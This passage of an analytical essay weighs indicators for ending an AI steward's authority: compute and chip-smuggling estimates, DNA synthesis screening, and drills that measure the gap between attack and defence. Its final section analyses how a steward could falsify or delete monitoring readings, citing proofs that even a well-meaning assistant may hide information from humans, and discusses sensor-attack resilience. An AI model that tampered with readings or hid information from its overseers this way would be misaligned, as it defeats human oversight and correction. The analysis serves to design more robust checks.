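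Air-quality permits provide another check. American data centres normally need one for their backup diesel generators, and it lists the number and power of the generators the owner plans to install. Owners often buy enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak demand. But some of the largest sites have much less backup, and owners may change their plans.

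In the last step, researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the power available to the computers by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. If they do not know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

Two data centres that appear from above to use the same amount of power could differ in compute by a factor of more than two and a half. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for computing, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The figure for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is about 1,240.

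Epoch's power estimates have held up fairly well. The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of other figures, where these were available, and the researchers expect 80 per cent of estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They have made mistakes, such as initially misidentifying the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), unrealistic for a building of that size. Errors at different sites partly cancel out, but a wrong assumption about one owner's chips would affect all of that owner's sites in the same direction.

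In November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of power for computing, and soon afterwards it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW. As of 3 December, the group estimated that the database included 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage had grown rapidly since the database started a year earlier with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute.

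The database still misses about 54 per cent, or 21 per cent at the most favourable end of the interval. Even at 21 per cent, a rival could keep twice the threshold amount outside it. The missing sites include many that use less than 100 MW, sites in places that do not publish permits, and ordinary Amazon buildings, which have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Sales data limit how much could be hidden, since most of the chips in unseen buildings went to well-known buyers. But somebody trying to stay under a threshold would choose the sites and suppliers that outsiders find hardest to trace.

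Satellite images can help catch false claims about buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and finds inconsistencies. It suggests using images as one layer of checks on a future AI agreement. But satellites can't see the chips indoors, and even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it. This is a serious gap for the steward tripwire, because a building looks the same whether its chips are running the steward's software or someone else's.

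### Missing chips

Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how well outsiders can count chips that somebody wants to hide. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses two methods to estimate how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

The diversion method starts with chips that leave the legal supply chain. The cases Epoch compiled from indictments and news investigations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two sets of allegations, one about employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

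The researchers reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, but they considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. They based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because they had no better evidence.

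The resale method starts with sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Journalists had found dozens of vendors there. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each, then added an estimate for buyers who bypass the market. Sales per vendor could plausibly range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. Combining them gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The rough agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, although they are not fully independent because both use some of the same news reports.

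If the American companies had each been brought well below 10 per cent, the rival tripwire would depend on China, counted as a single holder. According to Epoch, the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Epoch puts the median smuggling estimate at about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. Manufacturers' sales already include the smuggled chips, so that total stays the same whichever smuggling estimate is right.

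| Smuggled compute (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Share of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 1.49 million | 6.8% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 8.5% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 2.8 million | 12.7% |

The best estimate puts China's share of compute below the 10 per cent threshold, but nobody could be confident that it is. The share would exceed 10 per cent if smugglers had brought in more than 1 million H100-equivalents. If the uncertainty is lognormal, as is common in such estimates, the chance of that is about one in five. If a false release is ten times as bad as a false retention, people can accept only a 9 per cent chance that the share is above the threshold, so stewardship would continue under the default rule.

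The table also treats the 1.2 million and the 22 million as exact, and does not define what counts as China's compute. Customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that about 10 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in China, which is right at the threshold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which would be 12 per cent of the same world stock, but this includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services that Chinese companies rent. Without a definition, lawyers could agree on the facts about every chip and still argue for years over whether the tripwire had been crossed.

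More investigation helps mostly by making a very low total for diverted chips less plausible. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume. Ruling out a very high total would take evidence of where the chips are.

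### Following every chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes getting that evidence by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. Alternatively, new chips could respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response would show the maximum distance between the chip and the server. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

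Tracking new chips would reduce the missing chips' share of the world's stock, though it would not find them. In the example, the low and high estimates of smuggling differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 6 percentage points of the world's stock. If that stock quadrupled and inspectors could account for every new chip, the same gap would be only 1.5 points. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips has been doubling every nine months, so quadrupling the stock might take about a year and a half. If the steward halted chip production, perhaps for good safety reasons, the gap would stay at 6 points.

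A chip's location does not show who controls it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks on what large collections of chips are doing and whether anyone has an undeclared collection. Each layer is meant to work even if the others fail. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do. Taps on the cables between chips could show whether the traffic matches the declared work, and sensors could check whether that work accounts for the electricity used. The remaining layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images only as a supplement.

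With all six in place, outsiders might be able to measure the steward's share, which they cannot do from fans and permits. But engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews could be ready much sooner, but they work best when hiding something takes many human accomplices, and a steward that ran its data centres with robots might need none.

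Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could itself concentrate information and power, so it matters a great deal who runs the inspections. Scher and Thiergart point out that compute is easier to monitor when it is concentrated, because fewer governments have to cooperate. This is a problem for the rival tripwire, because chips would be spreading to more holders as the world approached the threshold, making them harder to count just as the count began to matter.

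### Thresholds go out of date

Even if inspectors could count every chip, the threshold would still reflect a judgement about how much compute is dangerous, and that amount falls as researchers find more efficient algorithms. If the compute needed to build a particular dangerous system halved every year, a project that needed 2.2 million H100-equivalents when the agreement was signed would need only about 69,000 five years later, fewer than the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has now.

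A threshold set as a share of the world's compute goes out of date even faster, because the total also grows. If the stock quadrupled in eighteen months while algorithms improved at the rate already assumed, a holder that stayed just below 10 per cent would end up with about eleven times its initial compute, relative to what a dangerous system requires.

The drafters could lower the threshold every year on a fixed schedule, but they would have to forecast algorithmic progress over the whole stewardship. A panel of experts could revise it instead, but the panel would need to know about the best existing algorithms, which the steward might have invented and kept secret.

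Secret algorithms would undermine the steward tripwire too. If the steward had 20 per cent of the world's chips, it would be below the 30 per cent limit. But if its software got ten times as much work out of each chip as anyone else's, its chips would do 2.5 times as much work as all the others combined. Its share of the world's effective computing power would be 71 per cent.

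## DNA synthesis and the spread of dangerous capabilities as indicators

A person could start a pandemic with far fewer chips than they would need to build a rival superintelligence, but they would almost certainly need synthetic DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), says researchers compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which governments could try to block a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. None looked as promising, because a DNA order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. For the same reason, DNA orders are a natural place to look for signs that the danger has passed.

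### Who makes synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis builds a chosen sequence from scratch instead of copying it from an organism. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA online. Some companies sell short strands called oligonucleotides, while others sell pieces long enough to encode a whole gene. According to IFP, about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, with 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. Up to five times as many make short strands.

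Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, put the American share of the world DNA synthesis market at 55 per cent and report that about four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk trade. Someone with access to those companies' orders would learn a lot about bulk DNA but very little about the dozens of smaller firms that make unusually long or complex sequences.

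Outsiders could track the total volume of DNA made, the share of orders that companies screen, or the number of orders that screening flags.

### Why volume says little

Vaccine work and weapons work both use synthetic DNA, so both raise the total volume of orders. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from scientists, technology executives and former officials, calls for mandatory screening but also credits online DNA orders with speeding up vaccine development. In a pandemic, volume would probably jump as laboratories rushed to develop tests and treatments. It might also rise every year as the world built up its defences, and it would fall if the world abandoned medical research.

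An attacker would also need only a tiny fraction of the DNA sold. In 2002, scientists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch. The equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000, according to IFP. The American market was worth $1.6 billion in 2024, so such an order would be less than one part in 1.6 million of that year's sales. Hovde and colleagues cite a forecast of $9.3 billion by 2034, which implies growth of about 19 per cent a year. At that rate, ordinary growth adds $1,000 to annual sales roughly every two minutes.

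No upper or lower threshold on the volume of DNA synthesized would make sense as a trigger for ending stewardship. The volume is still worth measuring, because calculating the share of synthesized DNA that companies screen requires knowing the total.

### The missing fifth

DNA synthesis companies that screen orders check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Hovde and colleagues report that experts think 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened. This figure is widely repeated but rests on little evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* traces it to a 2017 estimate by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body whose members promise to screen, that its members had 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis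 capacity. The 20 per cent is the remaining share.

The subtraction assumes that every member screens everything, that no other company screens anything, and that orders are spread in proportion to capacity. None of these assumptions is quite right, and the result could be too high or too low. The estimate is also nine years old, comes from the industry itself and leaves out short strands, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to dismiss a steward.

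IFP wants more than 80 per cent of companies to be screening both orders and customers by 2030. This is confused with the other 80 per cent figure, but it is a target and counts companies, not capacity. If the 40 largest of the world's 200 gene-length suppliers had 80 per cent of capacity and were the only ones to screen, coverage would be 80 per cent by capacity but 20 per cent by number of companies. Drafters of a tripwire would have to specify the measure.

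They would also need to know how risk changes with screening coverage. IFP describes a model of a hypothetical attacker who may be deterred, refused, reported to the police or successful. In this model, going from 10 to 20 per cent coverage barely helps, because the attacker can easily end up with a company that does not screen. The benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent would reduce risk much more than a rise from 10 to 30. These results depend on assumptions about attackers whom nobody has observed.

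Companies can also screen carelessly. IFP's other target is for 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If that means 90 per cent of those that screen, meeting both targets exactly would mean about 72 per cent of companies screen well.

Outsiders can measure the quality of DNA synthesis screening by posing as customers. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a non-profit, to test suppliers using sequences of varying risk and customers with different attributes. This is close to what an externally observable indicator requires, because the testers see what a company does and don't have to trust its account of its procedures.

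But the results of such tests are sensitive. IFP mentions three studies that its authors worked on or reviewed, all unpublished, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses. The guide also argues that screening deters attackers best when they cannot tell which companies screen. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison may overstate how well screening deters attackers, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with LoJack, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Still, if secrecy helps at all, it conflicts with a public tripwire. A possible compromise is for independent testers to publish the overall share of orders that companies screen well, without naming any company.

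### Counting suspicious orders

The number of flagged orders seems to track the danger more closely than the total number of orders, but most flags probably concern legitimate research. If companies received a million orders a year, ten of them from would-be attackers, and screening caught all ten while also flagging 1 per cent of the legitimate orders, investigators would see about 10,010 flags. Doubling the attackers' orders would raise that to about 10,020, an increase nobody would notice.

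The number of flags also depends on what companies screen for. IFP notes that they use different databases because no government has issued a sufficiently detailed standard. A voluntary consortium has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences to help create one. Whenever regulators add sequences to the screening list, flags will rise even if nobody has become more dangerous. Flags may also fall because attackers know that companies keep records. The open letter gives this deterrent effect as one reason to require record-keeping.

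A count of flagged DNA orders that investigators could not explain would be more useful than a count of all flagged orders. It would be much smaller and would depend less on how many virologists ordered DNA that year. But a low count could mean only that the steward was deterring attackers.

### Screening law in late 2026

The United States considerably tightened its rules on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the policy's requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight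 years, and screen all orders above a minimum length using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and researchers who break it can be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

The new policy replaces a 2024 framework that let suppliers certify themselves. Under it, NIST will test both the screening systems and the suppliers, which could eventually produce a much better figure than the one from 2017.

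The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market, and NTI wants Congress to combine them. Until Congress acts, a later administration can rewrite the policy, and NIST may not get the funding its work depends on.

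The EU was further behind, and in June 2026 an EU-wide duty to screen was still a proposal. In its proposal for a Biotech Act, the European Commission said that national rules on screening were "divergent or absent". The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, welcomed the proposal's list of technologies and synthetic sequences to be controlled. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions* reported that ministers agreed that June on their position on a companion directive but were only starting to discuss the regulation itself.

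American rules may have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. China, which has a third of the gene-length suppliers, is harder to assess. In January 2026, Hovde and colleagues found that only one Chinese company had declared that it complied with the American framework then in force, although others belong to the trade consortium and say they screen.

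Outsiders can easily check laws and certificates for DNA synthesis screening, but these count towards a handback only if humans run the screening. If the AI steward screened every order on Earth, coverage would be 100 per cent only until the steward left.

### DNA printed in the laboratory

Screening works because customers have to order DNA from a company. A benchtop synthesiser lets users print DNA in their own laboratory instead. Outsiders may learn who bought the machine and how many supplies it uses, but not what it makes. The Arms Control Association notes that laboratories have had such machines since the 1980s, and that newer ones can make longer strands more quickly and without hazardous chemicals.

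The American policy will require new DNA synthesis machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's concern that the rule does not apply to the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

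IFP says there are few benchtop DNA synthesisers so far, and argues that building in controls now would be far easier than retrofitting thousands of devices later. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening projects, so their admission that screening may become less robust than they had hoped is worth taking seriously.

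The share of DNA orders that companies screen could rise while the world became less safe, because benchtop machines let people make DNA without ordering it. Suppose companies made all the world's DNA and screened 80 per cent of it. If they later screened 95 per cent of orders, but unmonitored machines made 30 per cent of the world's DNA, only 66.5 per cent of all DNA would be screened. A tripwire set at 90 per cent of orders would then end stewardship even though a smaller share of the world's DNA was being screened.

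### Access, ability and use

DNA is only one ingredient of an attack, and most people would not know how to use it. A broader indicator would measure how widely the capability to cause a catastrophe has spread. It could count the people who can get the necessary tools (access), those who could carry out an attack with them (ability), or those who are trying to (use).

Access to AI tools is spreading quickly. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw. In late 2026, the best of these open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones. AI is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been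 falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

If costs kept falling 13-fold a year and dangerous tasks followed the same trend, a task that took $1 million of AI use today would cost less than $1,000 in about two years and eight months. Both assumptions could be wrong. In particular, a model's score on science questions may not predict how useful it would be in a weapons project.

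Access to dangerous capabilities is unlikely to shrink much, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or make people forget a published method. A tripwire that required access to fall below a threshold might therefore never be triggered unless the steward took a measure as strict as confiscating people's computers. The fall in access would then be evidence only of the steward's strictness.

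People with dangerous skills are much harder to count. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people could assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. Even if that estimate is right, the danger also depends on how many of them would want to. If one in a million would, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If AI gave 30 million people the same skills and the proportion stayed the same, the expected number would be 30. Bostrom's point that nobody knows the number of people who would want to cause such harm to within several orders of magnitude also applies here, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if we could count everyone with the skills.

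It is easier to test how much AI adds to a person's ability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without access to AI models. The experiment lasted eight weeks, according to IFP. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

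IFP, whose authors work for one of the trial's funders, adds that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 tasks. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in AI's favour would be about 1 in 7,000. But the same people did all the tasks, so a group that happened to include more dexterous novices could have done better on most of them. The trial is reassuring about complete novices using mid-2025 models, but much less informative about trained biologists or late-2026 models. IFP would bet that it is the last null result of its kind.

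The trial also shows why written tests are a poor substitute for laboratory trials. The open letter says that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialities, yet it calls the evidence on what this means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Somebody who relied on test scores would have expected the novices to benefit more than they did. But laboratory trials are slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published, newer models had replaced the ones they tested, and freely available models had probably caught up with the tested ones.

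Outsiders can see almost no use of dangerous capabilities in biology. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and a count of zero has the same weaknesses as an indicator as fifty years without an incident. Cyberattacks are common enough to show a trend. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Because of this resale, the lag between open and closed models overstates how long a capability stays out of attackers' hands.

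The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So access had spread and use had risen, but the harm depended on whether organisations had taken well-known precautions, and those that hadn't were already in danger before September.

### The gap between attack and defence

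The better indicator is therefore the gap between what attackers could do and what defenders could stop if the steward were gone. The world can stay safe however widely access spreads, as long as defences improve faster. In Bostrom's world of easy nuclear weapons, for example, affordable protection would end the danger even if anyone could still make a bomb.

IFP describes a similar gap in biology, a period of risk that begins when the ability to attack becomes widespread and lasts until defences such as vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment catch up. Screening is meant to delay attacks while these defences are developed. On this view, high screening coverage shows that people are managing the danger, while good defences show that it is ending.

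AI progress could widen or narrow the gap. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI can expand the solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity. The same model might both design vaccines faster and give terrorists better advice, so counting the people who have it would not show which use was having the greater effect.

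The "gap" can be measured only if both sides are in the same units, and time is a reasonable choice for pandemics. Suppose that an outbreak doubles every five days, nobody slows it down, and doctors discover it when 100 people are infected. It would reach a billion people about 116 days later. Defenders would have to develop a countermeasure and protect most people within that time. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

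Real outbreaks slow down when people stay at home, so the gap would be smaller than those numbers suggest. But the calculation still shows which improvements matter. Detecting the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000 gains 33 days. Masks and clean air that stretched the doubling time from five days to ten would gain another 116 days, and would also work against a new pathogen.

### What it would take to measure the gap

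On the attackers' side, researchers would have to repeat trials like that of Hong and colleagues every few months, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials and including trained biologists and programmers as well as novices. They should test the leading closed models as well as the open ones. Open models are only months behind, so the closed ones show what everyone will soon have. Defences that could only just cope with today's open models would soon be inadequate.

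People would have to measure defenders' performance, because plans and stockpiles can look impressive and still fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides biodefence into prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. Each could have its own test. For detection, organisers might release a harmless marker without warning and time how long health services take to notice it. For response, they might ask manufacturers to produce and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar but mild virus. Current systems might do badly, since according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), American biosecurity governance is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

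The overall score should be the time the slowest region takes to get through every stage from detection to protection, not an average. Excellent detection is of little use if the vaccine takes two years, and a pandemic that one region fails to contain can reach all the others. For cyberattacks, the equivalent is how well a typical hospital or water company withstands hired attackers with the latest models. Nearly everything the British agency saw could have been prevented, so tests of the best-defended networks would make defenses look much stronger than they usually are.

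A tripwire for pandemics might end the steward's authority over biotechnology once human-run services had passed three annual drills in a row. To pass a drill, they would have to protect even the region that takes longest to protect within half the time a fast outbreak would take to become a catastrophe. This resembles the six-month test that Molodecky and Sutter propose for the polio programme. Halving the time leaves a margin for attackers who do better than the testers expected. Stewardship would continue by default, since ending it by mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people.

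Such drills would be expensive, and they would test only attacks that somebody had thought of. Publishing detailed results would show attackers where to strike, so the public might learn little more than whether the world had passed. That result would be externally observable only if people trusted the testers and the steward had no part in choosing, running or marking the tests.

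## When the steward runs the sensors or edits the data

A steward that controls the measurements can trigger a tripwire, or keep it from triggering, without changing the danger the tripwire is meant to detect. It can make an instrument record a false value, or alter correct readings before people see them. How much people can still learn depends on what they know about the steward's motives and how many of the instruments it controls.

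### Why a steward would falsify a reading

The obvious motive for tampering with the monitoring is to keep power, but a steward with no wish to rule might also do it if it sincerely believed that a handback would be disastrous. It would think people were about to risk hundreds of millions of lives because of a number it could easily change.

Even a benevolent steward might alter a reading instead of leaving it alone and explaining its worries. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem, in which an AI assistant has exactly the same goals as a human. It proves that in some situations even the best possible assistant has to interfere with what the human observes. An action counts as interference if the assistant could have done something else that had the same effects on the world and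 left the human better informed.

In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work on the machine, but can influence the human only by hiding entries. It therefore hides the versions that won't work, and the human installs one that does. If the assistant could tell the human which version to choose, it wouldn't need to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds for any assistant that can send unlimited messages without penalty.

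Even if a steward could communicate freely, people might not believe its warning that handback would be disastrous, because a steward that wanted to keep power would say the same thing. Some warnings would also be dangerous to prove. A steward that had discovered an easy way to make a pandemic virus could not safely publish the method to show that the danger remained, so it might hold the indicator short of its threshold instead. In an experimental model, Emmons and colleagues found that assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere. A steward that ran the world's surveillance would have a great deal of private information.

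A steward might also interfere because it expects people to make mistakes. In another example, a person chooses between an option worth nothing and one worth either 1 or 7. A short summary shows which option is better, and the full manual also shows its value. The model assumes that people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. With the summary, the person compares an average of 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person makes more mistakes when the option is worth only 1, which lowers the average to 3.86. A steward could similarly decide that people would handle a clear "not passed" better than a reading just short of the threshold, and round the reading down.

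The third motive is to learn what people want. An assistant can disguise the options it offers in order to learn from the human's choice, and a steward might fake a "passed" reading to see how people behave during a handback.

These proofs use tiny examples to show that such cases exist, but they don't show that the cases are common. They are still a good reason not to assume that a steward with the right values would always report accurately.

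### What a biased reading is worth

People can learn something even from readings they know the steward may have falsified. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows an assistant's policy, meaning how it chooses what to do in each situation, can still form calibrated beliefs. Events that the human thinks are 70 per cent likely will happen about 70 per cent of the time. Interference makes the human less certain but not systematically wrong. A calibrated probability estimate of the assistant's policy is also enough.

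Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger has passed. An indicator reads either "passed" or "not passed", and it is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger has passed. If nobody interferes with it, a reading of "passed" raises the probability that the danger has passed to 90 per cent, and "not passed" lowers it to 10 per cent.

Now suppose the steward wants to stay and forces a "not passed" reading half the time. Imagine 100 worlds where the danger has passed and 100 where it remains. Where the danger has passed, the steward forces a "not passed" reading in 50 worlds, and the indicator gives one by mistake in 5 of the other 50, for a total of 55. Where the danger remains, the steward forces 50 such readings and the indicator correctly gives another 45, for a total of 95. The danger has passed in 55 of the 150 worlds with a "not passed" reading, or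 about 37 per cent.

A "passed" reading is as informative as before, because the steward never forces one. It appears in 45 of the worlds where the danger has passed and 5 of those where it remains, so it still raises the probability that the danger has passed to 90 per cent. But it now appears in a quarter of all the worlds instead of half, which benefits the steward because this reading could end its rule.

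| How often the steward forces "not passed" | Probability that the danger has passed after a "not passed" reading | Chance of a "passed" reading if the danger has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 90% |
| 10% of the time | 17% | 81% |
| 50% of the time | 37% | 45% |
| 90% of the time | 48% | 9% |
| Always | 50% | 0% |

A steward that wants to leave early has the opposite incentive, to fake a "passed" reading. It might think it wrong to rule people without their consent, or it might be hostile and want to escape the scrutiny that comes with office while keeping the robots and data centres. If the steward forced a "passed" reading half the time, that reading would raise the probability only to about 63 per cent, while "not passed" would still lower it to 10 per cent.

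People therefore need to know which way the steward is biased before they can interpret either reading. If it forces "passed" a quarter of the time and "not passed" another quarter, a "passed" reading moves the probability only to 70 per cent and a "not passed" reading only to 30 per cent. A clever steward that wanted to stay might pretend to be eager to leave, so that people would discount a "passed" reading.

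If a false release were ten times as bad as a false retention, people could accept at most a 9 per cent chance that the danger remained. None of these readings would then be enough to end stewardship. After a "passed" reading, the chance is 10 per cent if the steward wants to stay and 37 per cent if it wants to leave.

Taking more readings helps only if the steward does not falsify them all. Suppose people see ten "not passed" readings in a row, and that the indicator's own errors are independent. If the steward tosses a coin before each reading to decide whether to force it, the probability that the danger has passed falls to 0.4 per cent. If it tosses the coin only once, and then forces either every reading or none, the probability is about 43 per cent. This is higher than the 37 per cent after a single reading, because such a long run mostly suggests that the steward is forcing the result.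 A steward with a settled plan seems more likely than one that decides at random each time, so people should not treat a long series of readings from the same source as strong evidence.

The steward could delete readings instead of forging them. If it deleted half of all "passed" readings and nothing else went missing, a missing reading would be as strong a sign that the danger had passed as a "passed" reading. But if instrument faults also wiped out a fifth of all readings at random, a missing reading would raise the probability that the danger had passed to only 70 per cent. If stewardship continues by default when a reading is missing, deletion helps the steward as much as forgery does and is easier to blame on a fault.

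### Outvoting the corrupted sensors

If the steward controls only some of the instruments, people may be able to work out the truth from the rest. Control engineers have studied this problem because attackers can interfere with sensors in power grids, factories and cars. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) models an attacker who controls up to s sensors and can make them report anything at any time. Nobody else knows which sensors these are, but the set does not change. The paper assumes that the system follows known linear rules and that the other sensors are perfectly accurate.

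Engineers call a system observable if accurate readings over time are enough to determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that when an attacker controls up to s sensors, people can recover the true state whatever the attacker does if and only if the system would stay observable after losing any 2s sensors.

The number is 2s rather than s because people have to rule out every rival explanation. Suppose two explanations fit the readings, each with at most s corrupted sensors. Together, they include at most 2s corrupted sensors, so the remaining sensors fit both explanations. If those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

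An attacker who can corrupt s sensors can hide which of two states is real if both would produce the same readings on all but 2s of the sensors. When the first state is real, the attacker can make half of those 2s sensors report what they would in the second state. People would see exactly the same readings if the second state were real and the attacker had corrupted the other half to match the first.

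For example, suppose five sensors measure the same number, such as how many chips a data centre contains, and the attacker has corrupted two. Removing any four leaves one sensor, which is enough to determine the number, so the condition holds. If the true figure is 80,000 and both corrupted sensors report 30,000, the three that agree on 80,000 must be right, because only two sensors are corrupted.

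Suppose two of four sensors are corrupted. If two read 80,000 and the other two read 30,000, no calculation can reveal which pair is accurate. More generally, nobody can guarantee that they will recover the true value once an attacker controls half the sensors.

An accurate majority isn't always enough either. Suppose five instruments are used to find two unknown numbers, such as the chips in each of two countries, and any two accurate instruments can determine both. If an attacker has corrupted two instruments, removing twice that many leaves only one, which can't determine both numbers. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example. The first sensor's reading fits either of two states, the second and third fit only one of them, and the fourth and fifth fit only the other. People can't tell which pair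 is corrupted, even though three of the five sensors are accurate.

Detecting corruption takes fewer accurate sensors than correcting it. Mishra and colleagues compare the problem to error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can detect or repair damage. Let θ be the largest number for which people could lose any θ sensors and still determine the state. They can detect corruption in up to θ sensors, but can correct it only if fewer than (θ + 1)/2 sensors are corrupted. If all the sensors measure the same quantity, θ is one less than the number of sensors.

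| Sensors measuring the same number | Corrupted sensors people can always correct for | Corrupted sensors people can always detect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 |

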